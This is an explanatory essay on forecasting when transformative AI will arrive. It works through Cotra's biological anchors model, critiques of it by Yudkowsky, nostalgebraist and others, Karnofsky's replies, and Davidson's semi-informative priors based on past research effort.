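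### The allowance for worse engineering

Cotra sets the conversion factor C at 1,000 for the lifetime anchor and 1 for the evolution anchor. The factor of ten in F allows for engineers' designs being worse than evolution's. It multiplies the compute needed for training by about 60 (10^1.8), because a larger network also needs more examples.

Cotra based the factor of ten partly on Christiano's comparisons of machines with their natural counterparts and partly on comparisons of AI models with animals. For example, AlphaStar uses about as much computation as a honeybee's brain, and she found the two about equally impressive. Alexander objects that he can't see how to compare playing *StarCraft II* with being a bee.

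For the lifetime anchor, Cotra had more direct evidence. GPT-3 had trained on about 100 human lifetimes of experience, at 32 years each, OpenAI Five on 200 and AlphaStar on 10,000, and none was close to transformative. She also thought that a brain's computation over a lifetime is more like the energy needed to make an object than the energy needed to run it, and machines do worse on the energy needed to make them. Babies may also be born with a basic grasp of faces, language and physical objects that a machine would have to acquire. She describes her choice of three orders of magnitude as somewhat arbitrary.

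The evidence from energy use is the weakest, because F is a count of operations and the price of computation already reflects inefficient hardware. The comparisons with animals do concern computation, but they depend on judging how intelligent a bee is.

Removing the factor of ten would bring the horizon anchors forward by roughly five to seven years, and removing the factor of 1,000 would return the lifetime requirement to 10^24 FLOP.

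### From a requirement to a year

Three trends determine when a developer can afford the computation required for training: computation gets cheaper, developers spend more on their largest training runs, and better methods reduce the amount of computation needed.

In 2020 one dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. For comparison, Alexander notes that the Manhattan Project took about 0.5% of US GDP at its height.

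The next table shows roughly what this implies, assuming a US economy of $21 trillion in 2020 that grows by 3% a year.

| Year | Largest training budget | FLOP per dollar | Affordable FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^29 |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 10^20 | 4.5 × 10^31 |

Spending reaches its limit in the early 2040s and then grows only as fast as the economy.

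The third trend, improvement in algorithms, lowers the amount of computation required. Cotra's main evidence, which Alexander quotes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Software for a standard type of optimisation problem had improved slightly faster over two decades. Cotra assumed a longer halving time of two to three years for most anchors, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but can't measure progress towards a transformative model until somebody has trained one. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

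She limited how far better methods could reduce each requirement. The lifetime anchor's median could fall to about 10^26 FLOP by 2100, the short-horizon anchor's to 3 × 10^29 and the genome anchor's to 3 × 10^30.

If the medium-horizon requirement halves every two and a half years, it falls from 3 × 10^34 FLOP in 2020 to 3 × 10^31 in 2045. The affordable amount in 2045 is 4.5 × 10^31 FLOP, so the requirement has only recently become affordable. By the same method, the median requirement becomes affordable in about 2028 for the lifetime anchor, about 2036 for the short-horizon anchor and about 2043 for the genome anchor.

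These are only the dates for the medians, and each anchor has a wide distribution around its median. To get the probability for a given year, Cotra found the chance under each anchor that the requirement would be affordable by then, multiplied it by the anchor's weight and added up the results. Suppose that for some year these chances were 90% for the lifetime anchor, 80% for the short horizon, 60% each for the genome and the medium horizon, 25% for the long horizon and 10% for evolution. (These numbers are invented.) The sum is

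0.05 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.49

Cotra gave the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that the requirement is larger than evolution's total. She assumed that nobody would build transformative AI this century in that case, so her forecast can never go above 90%.

According to Epoch AI, Ajeya Cotra's probabilities for transformative AI were about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and she rounded her median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She also published a conservative forecast with a median of about 2090 and an aggressive one with a median of about 2040. She thought the model probably overestimated the near-term probabilities, since regulation and other obstacles could cause delays. She also thought it probably underestimated the long-term ones, since researchers would probably find routes that don't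 involve scaling up the methods of 2020.

### How much depends on cheaper hardware?

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole model amounted to little more than the assumption that Moore's law will continue indefinitely. If computation keeps getting cheaper, people will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, even enough to replay evolution, so the biology seems to matter little. Alexander replies in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that continued hardware growth is one of many background assumptions, such as the assumption that a meteor won't hit the Earth first. Given those assumptions, he says, the model is useful for calculating when transformative AI will arrive.

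One way to test the criticism is to hold hardware prices at their 2020 level and change nothing else. By 2100, better methods would have reduced the genome anchor's requirement to 3 × 10^30 FLOP, but that would cost $30 trillion, and the spending limit would be about $2.2 trillion. Even the short-horizon requirement would cost $3 trillion. Only the lifetime anchor's median would be comfortably affordable this century, and it has 5% of the weight. If prices instead keep falling but methods stop improving, the genome anchor's date moves only from about 2043 to about 2059.

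Nostalgebraist is right that the forecast needs hardware to keep improving. The comparison with a meteor strike is too generous, because any forecaster can ignore a possibility that remote, while hardware progress can slow gradually. According to Alexander's 2022 essay, Cotra acknowledged a recent halving time of three to four years, longer than the two and a half she assumed.

However, a moderate slowdown would change the forecast only slightly. If prices halved every three and a half years, the medium-horizon date would move from about 2045 to about 2048. The forecast also depends on the biology, because continued growth implies only that people will eventually be able to afford each requirement. The anchors turn this into dates as different as 2028 and 2045.

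Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and she based her forecast for it largely on the study of image classifiers. Nostalgebraist thanked her for being open about this but complained, almost in passing, that she had "spent time on the wrong things". This turned out to be more important than nostalgebraist's other criticism, because the forecast was later most wrong about algorithmic progress.

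Alexander's check in 2022 had not revealed the problem. He changed the anchors' weights, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, lowered economic growth to 2% and slowed the fall in hardware prices. He also sped up algorithmic progress, with a halving time of a year and a half. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes "don't really do much". But the faster algorithmic progress offset the changes that pushed the date back, so the test shows little about how much any one input matters.

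Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research noticed a related problem, which is that Cotra gave the training requirement a wide probability distribution but used a single value for inputs such as the halving time of hardware prices. He concluded that the model was overconfident, as Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Entering these rates as ranges would have given a wider spread of dates and might have helped the forecaster notice which rate mattered most.

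### Is it sound to average the anchors?

Alexander imagines a pessimist who says that estimates from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP barely constrain our expectations. That range slightly exaggerates the spread, because 10^24 is the lifetime figure before any adjustment. The medians that Cotra combined still span 13 orders of magnitude, from 10^28 to 10^41.

Cotra treated the anchors as rival hypotheses and mixed their probability distributions, so a 10% weight on the evolution anchor means a 10% chance that the requirement is somewhere around evolution's total. An ordinary weighted average of these medians would be useless, because the evolution anchor alone would contribute 10^40 FLOP and the other five would make no visible difference.

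David Roodman reviewed an early draft in April 2020 and mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* discusses another way to combine two estimates, which is to average them and give more weight to the more precise one. This method is standard when both estimates measure the same quantity and have bell-shaped uncertainties.

The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose one estimate is 10^30 and another is 10^36, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. If they are independent measurements of one quantity, the combined estimate is 10^33 with a standard deviation of 1.4 orders of magnitude. A mixture puts half the probability around 10^30 and half around 10^36, with a standard deviation of 3.6 orders of magnitude.

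For Cotra's anchors, a mixture is better than an average. The lifetime and evolution totals are reasonably good counts of different things, and it is unclear which, if either, resembles the training of a machine. Averaging them as if they were noisy measurements of the same quantity would produce a confident estimate in the middle that neither total supports.

However, Cotra chose the mixture's weights by judgment, and the mixture is only as good as those weights. Her six anchors also aren't fully independent. All except evolution use the same estimate of the brain's speed. If that estimate is ten times too low, correcting it raises the lifetime and genome requirements by one order of magnitude and the three horizon requirements by 1.8 orders. The horizon and genome anchors also share a formula for the number of training examples. Agreement between the anchors is therefore weak evidence that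 any of them is right.

Alexander points out that four of the six anchors give dates within twenty years of 2050, and that the forecasting site Metaculus had the same median as Cotra, 2052. He wonders whether this is reassuring or suspicious. Much of the anchors' apparent agreement results from the fast growth Cotra projects. The lifetime and medium-horizon medians differ by six and a half orders of magnitude, but her trends close that gap in about 17 years, so almost any set of requirements in that range would give dates that look close together.

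The overall median is also less sensitive to the extreme anchors than one might expect. The three anchors with the lowest compute estimates have 35% of the weight and the medium-horizon anchor has the next 30%, so the median falls near the middle of the medium-horizon anchor. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander reports that keeping only the middle anchor barely changes the estimates, and he isn't sure whether the method is working as intended or this is good luck. Someone who put more weight on either extreme would still get a different median.

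The early and late probabilities depend much more on the extremes. The lifetime anchor can provide up to half of the 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, although Cotra considered that anchor unlikely. Raising its weight from 5% to 20%, and lowering all the others to compensate, would increase that chance to about one in six. Much of the 20% chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive by 2100 comes from the evolution anchor and the arbitrary 10% assigned to requirements beyond it.

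Some readers valued the report's structure more than its numbers. In a reply to *Draft report on AI timelines*, one reader compares the report to a climate model and argues that people should change its inputs instead of averaging its date with dates from other methods. Someone who thinks data will be scarcer than computation, for example, can raise the requirement and make it fall as fast as they expect data collection to improve. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends the report as a way to set limits on the date, which takes less precision than estimating a median.

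## The objection that brains and machines use resources differently

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that forecasters can't predict AGI from biological computation, whichever quantity they measure, because the first AGI won't use computation the way brains or evolution did. His objection applies to Moravec's measurement of how fast a brain computes, to later totals of evolution's computation, and to Cotra's estimate of the computation needed to train a network about as powerful as a brain. Each new forecaster believed that earlier ones had measured the wrong quantity.

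### The twenty-watt argument

His main argument compares computation with energy:

1. A human brain runs on about 20 watts.
2. Nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once people can supply a computer with 20 watts.
3. That conclusion would be absurd because brains and computers use energy in such different ways.
4. Brains and the first AGI will use computation in very different ways too.
5. So the amount of computation a brain used is no better a guide to the date than the amount of energy.

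Comparing amounts of a resource gives an absurd answer for energy, so it isn't valid in general.

The fourth step is the most open to doubt, since nobody knows how the first AGI will use computation. Yudkowsky thinks this ignorance supports him, because not knowing how either brains or AGI use computation is no reason to link them. As he puts it, "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". We do know how a body turns food into the chemical fuel that drives the ion pumps in its neurons, and how a chip switches electric currents with transistors, so we can see that comparing the two in watts is hopeless. He expects that we would find equally large differences in how brains and AGI use computation if we knew as much about it, so he thinks we should already believe that comparing them by computation is hopeless too.

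The history of flight suggests that the third step is wrong. Bird muscle and petrol engines also use energy in very different ways, yet comparing their power-to-weight ratios gave a workable rough forecast, while comparing their energy use per kilometre did not. The mechanisms were equally different in both comparisons, but of the two quantities, only engine weight relative to power was holding inventors back.

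The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Christiano estimated that machines typically run two to three orders of magnitude less efficiently than their natural counterparts, so a machine equal to a brain would draw between 2 and 20 kilowatts, which may turn out to be about right. Power stations could supply that much decades before anyone built an electronic computer. Using power supply to forecast when AI would arrive fails because a lack of electricity was never what delayed AI, and it would fail even if brains and chips used energy in the same way.

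Yudkowsky's conclusion could still be true. Chanute could use the laws of aerodynamics to work out how light an engine had to be. Nobody has a comparable law for how much computation a mind needs, so forecasters need another reason to think the amount a brain uses is informative.

### One upbringing beside a training run

A comparison between a human upbringing and the training of an AI model depends heavily on which resource is measured. Over 30 years, a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s and 20 watts performs about 10^24 FLOP and uses 5.3 megawatt-hours. Cotra's figure of 3,000 years to read GPT-3's training text implies about 100 million tokens per year of nonstop reading. At that speed, someone who takes in language for four hours a day (an assumed figure) would get through 500 million tokens in 30 years.

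Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP and 300 billion tokens. The table also includes a hypothetical larger run, with the computation that Cotra's trends would make affordable in 2025 and an assumed 20 trillion tokens. The energy figures assume 5 × 10^10 operations per joule for GPT-3 and ten times as many for the larger run. Both efficiencies are well below the chips' rated efficiency, because chips are idle for much of a real training run until data arrives.

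| Resource | Upbringing | GPT-3 | GPT-3 ÷ upbringing | Larger run | Larger run ÷ upbringing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation (FLOP) | 10^24 | 10^23 | 0.1 | 4 × 10^26 | 400 |
| Energy (megawatt-hours) | 5.3 | 560 | 100 | 220,000 | 40,000 |
| Words or tokens | 5 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^11 | 600 | 2 × 10^13 | 40,000 |

A forecaster in 2020 who expected AGI as soon as a training run matched one human upbringing would have concluded that the date had already passed if they measured words or energy, but that it was two years away if they measured computation, since GPT-3 was a factor of ten short and computation was growing by half an order of magnitude a year. GPT-3's ratios to an upbringing on these three measures span a factor of 6,000. The larger run's ratios span only a factor of 100, and those for energy and words match only because of the round numbers assumed. Between the two runs, computation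 grows 4,000-fold, energy 400-fold and text 67-fold, so the choice of resource also changes how fast the gap seems to close.

Yudkowsky could take these figures as support, but the three ratios aren't equally good bases for a forecast. The energy ratio is the computation ratio multiplied by a measure of how inefficient the hardware is. At the assumed speed, a brain performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, a thousand times the figure assumed for GPT-3 in the table, so a computation ratio of 0.1 becomes an energy ratio of 100. Engineers can measure and improve that inefficiency separately, and it is irrelevant to the comparison. The word ratio depends on how much a learner learns from each example. It also leaves out what a child learns by seeing and touching, which may be most of what a child learns.

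### When watts would deserve the same treatment

Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy when it commissioned Cotra's report, answered Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He says he would be interested in a forecast based on power if several conditions held:

- There was a way to measure the power a machine uses for computing, leaving out waste.
- AI systems got steadily better as they used more of it.
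- Machines were only now coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power use.
- AI was only now beginning to succeed at tasks such as vision and speech recognition, which were probably important in evolution.
- AI had reached roughly insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses.
- No better measure with the same properties was available.

He thinks computation is the better measure, since he expects extra power to be useful mainly for extra computation. He also sees more reason to expect scientists to match the brain's efficiency in software than in hardware.

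This reply defeats the general form of the twenty-watt argument. Comparing amounts isn't valid for every resource, but the list gives reasons to treat computation differently from energy. Anyone could have checked several of those reasons in 2021. The condition about insects is the weakest because it depends on judging how clever an insect is, as Cotra's comparison of AlphaStar with a honeybee did.

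Karnofsky's conditions also concern running a mind more than training one, but the compute needed for training determines the date in Cotra's model.

### Better methods, or different ones

Cotra's model represents better methods as a halving of the required computation every two to three years. Yudkowsky objects that this describes a known approach getting faster, whereas he expects researchers to find a different one. They have every incentive to look for the approach that needs the fewest resources, and an outsider can't predict which one they will find. He doesn't believe that the makers of AGI will just run a more efficient version of today's training, with ten trillion rounds on a network of 300 trillion parameters. The first successful design might have an important component that isn't a neural network, and an estimate of parameters wouldn't apply to that component.

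To test the steady halving, he applies it to the past. If methods improve at that rate, people using older methods should be able to match a later result by using more computation:

| Later result | Methods allowed | Extra computation needed, by Yudkowsky's reckoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019 | Up to 2017 | About 2 times |
| AlphaGo's professional-level play at the board game Go | Up to 2006 | 8 to 16 times |
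| Any result of 2021 | Before deep learning, about 2006 | About 50 times |

His last figure is reasonable, since 15 years of halving gives a factor of 32 if each halving takes three years and 64 if it takes two and a half.

Yudkowsky doesn't find these implications credible. In 2006, researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers. In his example, the winning entry in the 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest with a large public set of training data, combined the predictions of 107 separate models. The team didn't train one much larger model instead because nobody then had a standard way to get better results from far more computation. Even 50 bigger computers would not have helped such a team much.

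Cotra replied in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that her definition gives lower requirements for past years. To find the requirement in a given year, she imagines a team of good researchers, about as large as AlphaGo's, with as much money as they need and two to five years to work. The requirement is the computation they would buy under their best plan. By that definition, she thought a team could have matched GPT a couple of years earlier with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, though she wasn't sure of the exact ratios. Kokotajlo suggested that the halving time was an average, and that methods for some tasks had improved much faster.

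Her definition makes the first two tests easier to pass, because the imaginary team can invent things. A team that started in 2006 might have discovered by 2011 how to train deep networks. The definition also makes the claim hard to check, since nobody has funded such a team.

Chess allows a more direct measurement. In the same discussion, a commenter compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with the much later Stockfish 8. Someone with Stockfish 8 could have won in 1995 using about one-fiftieth of the computation. Someone with modern hardware could have won for far less than a thousandth of what the winner spent on computing. By this measure, hardware contributed more than software. But if the target is the playing strength of 2015, software looks far more important, because Fritz couldn't reach that level with any realistic amount of extra computation.

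So the conversion factor for an old method depends on the target. It was about 50 for reaching 1995-level strength, but too large to be useful for reaching 2015-level strength. To explain this, Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that each algorithm improves with more computation over some range, beyond which the gains shrink rapidly, and that new algorithms help mostly by extending that range. If so, performance might rise smoothly with computation over decades even though no single method works over the whole period.

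Vanessa Kosoy was suspicious of the assumption that the relation would stay smooth across very different algorithms. She also pointed out that this picture gives little support to Cotra's central anchors, which apply 2020 algorithms to a brain-sized network. If those algorithms stop improving before networks reach that size, researchers will switch to others, which may need a quite different amount of computation.

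The tests from the past therefore seriously weaken a forecast that covers several decades, but do much less to weaken one that covers a few years. It is at least plausible that two-year-old methods could have matched GPT-2 with twice the computation, but not that the methods of 2006 could have matched the AI of 2021. Cotra's median was twice as far ahead as that 15-year gap.

### From evolution's cost towards one brain's

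Yudkowsky suggests that anyone who insists on using biology should at least use two anchors. One is the computation evolution used to produce brains, which he recalls a forecaster estimating at 10^43 operations in about 2006. The other is the computation of a single brain. The true requirement moves from the first towards the second as people learn more. Someone given an unlimited computer in 1960 might have had no quicker way to AGI than an enormous evolutionary tournament between programs. By 2020, researchers had gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. He thinks this moved the requirement about ten orders of magnitude closer to a single brain, and expects it to keep moving closer.

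This drift shows a direction but not a reliable rate, because the rate depends on an arbitrary choice of starting year. Ten orders of magnitude is 33 halvings. Spread over the years from 1960 to 2020, that is one halving every 1.8 years, only a little faster than Cotra assumed. Measured from 2006, when people still offered evolution's total as a forecast, it is one every five months. Yudkowsky himself advises against extrapolating the drift, partly because people in the leading laboratories may already know of methods that outsiders don't.

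Kokotajlo replied that Cotra's framework already lets better methods lower the requirements. It does, but Cotra caps the reduction in the short-horizon requirement at about one and a half orders of magnitude by 2100, far less than a single change of method on the scale Yudkowsky describes would produce.

Knowledge accumulates and is rarely lost, so an estimate based on the least efficient method anyone can imagine is more likely to be too high than too low. Yudkowsky says this was predictable for the 10^43 figure even before anyone knew that gradient descent would replace the method behind it. A forecaster who centres a wide distribution on such a figure is treating a likely overestimate as a best guess.

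### Limits on the date

Karnofsky accepts much of this objection and, in his essay on Cold Takes, argues for using the anchors to put limits on the date rather than to pinpoint it. He thinks transformative AI is more likely to come from narrow systems than from one giant run of trial and error. These systems would spread through the economy and attract money and data, and some combination of them would eventually automate enough of science. This could happen much sooner than the model implies if there is a breakthrough, or much later if training data runs short.

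The model gives an idea of when computation will be abundant. If Cotra's trends hold, by 2060 developers could afford some of the largest training runs anyone has thought necessary, and they would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then. On most subjects, he would translate that into a 60% to 65% probability that it will have arrived, but he lowers it to 50% because he thinks the burden of proof is on people who predict something so extraordinary. The table gives his probabilities and the range of other people's estimates that he could sympathise with.

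| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Estimates he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% |

These limits are loose, but they are enough for his purpose of deciding how seriously to take the possibility that transformative AI will arrive this century.

Cotra's report also argues that a method needing less computation would only make AI arrive earlier. The same reasoning underlies the use of evolution's total computation as an upper bound. It is a good answer to Yudkowsky's point about unforeseen methods, as long as the method needing more computation would work.

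Yudkowsky called this assumption tentative and probably false. He suspected that GPT's exact design, scaled up to human size and trained with 2021 techniques, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. An amount of computation can't be a soft upper bound if using it would not produce the forecast technology. Karnofsky doesn't expect the exact design to work either, but he thinks "something not too far off would be a strong contender", especially with decades of further innovation. He calls a slightly modified version of the assumption tentative and probably true.

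In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy points out a problem with the objection. If the resource-intensive route would work, the estimate is an upper bound and probably too high. If it might not work, the estimate is neither an upper bound nor predictably too high. Yudkowsky seems to want to say both that the estimate is worthless and that the date it gives is too late.

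He concedes that "there's some justice to that" and separates the two claims. The first is that the biological estimate says very little about when AGI will arrive. The second is that, judging by his own model, Cotra's dates are too late. The concession matters because the second claim no longer follows from the first, and he offers little that would let a reader check it. He declines to name a median year. Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten mentions that he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. (Alexander later judged Cotra's date twenty years too late, which fits the second claim better than the first.)

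Another objection to the upper bound came from the comments on Karnofsky's reply. GPT-3 learned by predicting the next word, and text to train on is plentiful. Nobody knows of a similar supply of examples for many harder tasks, and researchers lack good tests of whether a model has learned them. With enough computation but no suitable data, the date could be much later than the forecasting model implies. Karnofsky called this one of the most compelling objections to the report, and stronger than the points Yudkowsky had focused on. He still expected people to solve the problem within several decades, since money and effort would move to data once computation was plentiful. AI systems might also learn by competing with one another, as animals did, though that would take a great deal of computation.

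### Is the answer always thirty years?

Yudkowsky also suspects that Cotra's date has a psychological explanation. The writer Charles Platt observed that forecasts of human-level AI tend to put it thirty years after the forecast is made. Cotra's 2020 report, with its median of 2050, fits this pattern exactly. Yudkowsky suggests that adjustable inputs, such as how long better methods take to halve the computation needed, let a forecaster reach a date that sounds reasonable.

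Karnofsky replies that his own median is 40 years away, and that several people who used the same report have medians of 15 years or less. He also disputes that past forecasts follow Platt's rule closely. One commenter fitted a line to a collection of them, and the line predicted more than thirty years for a report written in 2020. The fit to the rule improved after the commenter dropped every forecast later than 2100, but the commenter admitted that this cutoff was arbitrary.

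A pattern like this can't show that a method is invalid. Karnofsky infers that Yudkowsky expects AGI to arrive roughly between 2025 and 2040. If it does, "a few decades" was a good answer for much of the late twentieth century, and Karnofsky thinks Moravec's early forecast would look impressive.

Some people treat the anchors as a default that a humble forecaster should move towards. Yudkowsky gives this view to a character called Humbali, who says that anyone unsure of their own forecast should spread their probability more widely, and that this means a later date. Yudkowsky answers with an extremely spread-out forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. It implies about a 99% chance that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which even Humbali finds overconfident. Doubt about a forecast is therefore a reason to return to what the forecaster believed before, not to adopt a later date.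 For someone who has rejected the anchors on their merits, that prior belief needn't be anywhere near 2050.

### The input that changed most

Shulman defended the focus on computation in the first comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue. He argued that progress in AI depends mainly on computation, human research effort and time. Computation has grown by many orders of magnitude and research effort by only a few. More computation also makes researchers more productive, because they can run more experiments. A forecast based on inputs should therefore include all three but give computation the most attention.

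Another commenter objected that knowledge accumulates, so even a constant number of researchers will keep improving the methods. Shulman agreed that if computation and labour had always grown together, the record couldn't show which mattered more. But he pointed to evidence that can separate their effects, including the chess experiments and studies of what happened when hardware trends changed abruptly. He also noted that new algorithms often work poorly on old hardware, so some apparent progress in software is adaptation to better machines.

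Shulman gives good reasons to choose computation over watts or words, but they concern how fast the available amount is growing, and Yudkowsky's complaint is about how much is needed. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If somebody calculates that it now takes an IQ of 200 and that the cleverest people have 190, the law implies that they will be able to destroy the world in 15 years. Even if the law were exactly true, that date would be worthless, because the 200 has no basis. In the general formula, the forecaster knows the growth rate, g, but has made up the amount needed, C × R.

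### How closely are the two amounts linked?

One commenter on Karnofsky's reply describes evolution and human research as two paths through a space of possible designs. The length of one path is evidence about the length of the other only if the two are correlated, and the commenter thinks forecasters need to show that they are. Researchers can use insight to make leaps that natural selection can't. Another commenter answers that researchers can also look at what evolution produced. Work on neural networks is partly an attempt to reverse-engineer the brain, so the path of research depends on the path of evolution.

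Karnofsky's argument requires less than either of them assumes. He doesn't think a difference between two processes refutes the guess that the second will need no more resources than the first. For evolution's total computation, he requires only that people can use computation at least as intelligently as natural selection did.

Another comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue comes closest to the central issue. Nobody knows how efficiently machines will use computation compared with the brain, and the ratio changes over time, but a forecaster can still give it a probability distribution. The anchors are more useful when that distribution is narrower.

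A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that before looking at biology, a forecaster's uncertainty about the computation AGI needs has a standard deviation of eight orders of magnitude. The forecaster then learns exactly what the brain used, and treats it as a measurement of the requirement with an error equal to the uncertainty in the conversion factor. If both uncertainties are bell-shaped on a scale of orders of magnitude, they combine as

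1 / new² = 1 / old² + 1 / conversion²

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster's estimate starts with a standard deviation of 8 orders of magnitude. If the conversion factor has a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude, the biological count reduces the forecaster's uncertainty to 2.8. If the conversion factor has a standard deviation of 15, the count reduces the uncertainty only to 7.1 and was hardly worth making. Yudkowsky's unknown key and unknown lock are the extreme case, in which the conversion factor is so uncertain that the count doesn't change the forecast.

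The evidence doesn't support that extreme for every anchor. Christiano's gaps between machines and their natural counterparts spanned only about five orders of magnitude, although the organs and devices had very different energy needs. The sample is small and informal, and it covers energy rather than computing speed, but it suggests that a natural system's needs are some guide to a machine's. A brain's speed is therefore a reasonable first guess at the speed a machine needs. Evolution's total computation is a much worse guide, because Shulman and Bostrom found no basis for estimating how much less engineers would need.

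The part of the objection that still holds concerns the compute needed for training, which Cotra's model requires and nobody can measure from a brain. That amount depends on the horizon, the length of one training example, and her plausible range for the horizon spans nine orders of magnitude. If available compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, the two ends of that range give forecast dates 18 years apart. The right horizon depends on the training method researchers end up using, so better measurements of the brain would not narrow the range.

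## Counting past research effort as failed attempts

Yudkowsky objects that brains and AI projects use computation in different ways. A forecaster can avoid this problem by using AI research itself as the past process. By most accounts the field began with a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and building AGI has been one of its central aims since. Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), treats all effort since then as a series of failed attempts and asks how likely the next attempts are to succeed.

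He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort goes into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI. By his estimate, that person should have thought in 2021 that AGI had about an 8% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. (His definition of AGI also requires that the software cost no more than a person doing the same work.)

### Updating on failure

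Davidson starts from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace put that chance at (N + 1) / (N + 2). His rule treats each day as a trial with the same unknown probability of success, and initially treats every value of that probability as equally likely. For AI, if each year counts as a trial, 64 failures by 2020 give a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

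Davidson thinks 20% is too high, because the same rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. Ambitious projects rarely go that well, and people knew this in 1956. He therefore keeps the method but starts from a lower probability. If the first trial had probability 1/m, then after n failures the next trial has probability 1 / (m + n), so it fails with probability (m + n − 1) / (m + n). When these probabilities are multiplied together for k trials in a row, each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves

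chance of no success in k trials = (m + n − 1) / (m + n + k − 1)

Davidson's central value for m is 300, which means a 50% chance of success in the first 299 years. After 64 years of failure, the chance of no success in the next 16 years is 363/379, or 0.958. That leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

The failures matter little here. They lower the chance of AGI in the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. If research had begun in 2021 with no earlier failures, the 16-year chance would have been 5.1%. In this model, a very low probability comes mainly from expecting, before any research began, that AGI would take many centuries. The long record of failure, which people sometimes cite as evidence that AGI must be far off, has a smaller effect.

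The formula above is one case of a more general rule, in which the weight given to each failure can vary. Davidson also considers a version that counts each failure double, which lowers the 4.2% to 3.6%. The starting date doesn't matter much either, unless ancient years count as much as modern ones. Counting from 2000, when by his estimate a computer as fast as the brain first became affordable, gives 4.8%. Counting from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, gives only 0.2% if every year counts equally. When Davidson instead weights each year by how much technology advanced, the whole period before 1956 amounts to 139 trials and the answer is 3.1%.

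### Where the 1 in 300 comes from

The starting probability has far more influence. An m of 100 gives 8.9% by 2036, and an m of 1,000 gives 1.5%. Davidson chose his value by comparing AGI with four reference classes:

| Reference class | Reasoning | First-year probability for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven successes took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; conservatively 1/300, optimistically 1/50 |
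| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | If there are ten, fewer than one should arrive every 20 years | Below 1/100 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open conjectures is solved each year | About 1/170 |

He considers the first class the most relevant, although a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed. The last class has the best data, but proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. He prefers a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100.

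Kahneman's colleague had a base rate for exactly what his team was doing, whereas Davidson has no earlier cases of a field building AGI. He knows how much effort has failed, but not how much a success takes, so he uses reference classes to guess that amount. The forecast therefore still needs something like a conversion factor, this time between AGI and the other goals researchers have pursued.

### Counting researchers and computation

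The calculation so far counts every year equally, however many researchers were working on AI. Davidson therefore repeats it, defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years devoted to AI to date. He assumes that this total grows by 11% a year, about as fast as the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown. That gives about 10.5 trials a year, or 671 between 1956 and 2020 and another 168 by 2036.

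These trials are smaller than calendar years, so each needs a smaller chance of success. Davidson sets that chance so that a field growing at a typical rate would get the same forecast as before. He uses 4.3% a year as the typical rate, the average growth of research effort in the United States from 1930 to 2014. At that rate, 299 years contain about 1,265 trials, so m is 1,266. The chance of no success by 2036 is then 1,936/2,104, so the chance of AGI by then is 8%.

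AI research has grown about two and a half times as fast as a typical field. If the trials are converted back into years, its 64 years of failure count as 159 typical years and the next 16 count as 40. The additional future attempts raise the forecast by more than the additional past failures lower it.

If the field grows at a constant rate, a faster rate multiplies past and future trials equally. Because 16 of the 80 years from 1956 to 2036 were still to come, the chance can't exceed 16/80, or 20%, however fast that rate is. A higher figure requires growth to speed up, or a reason to ignore the early failures.

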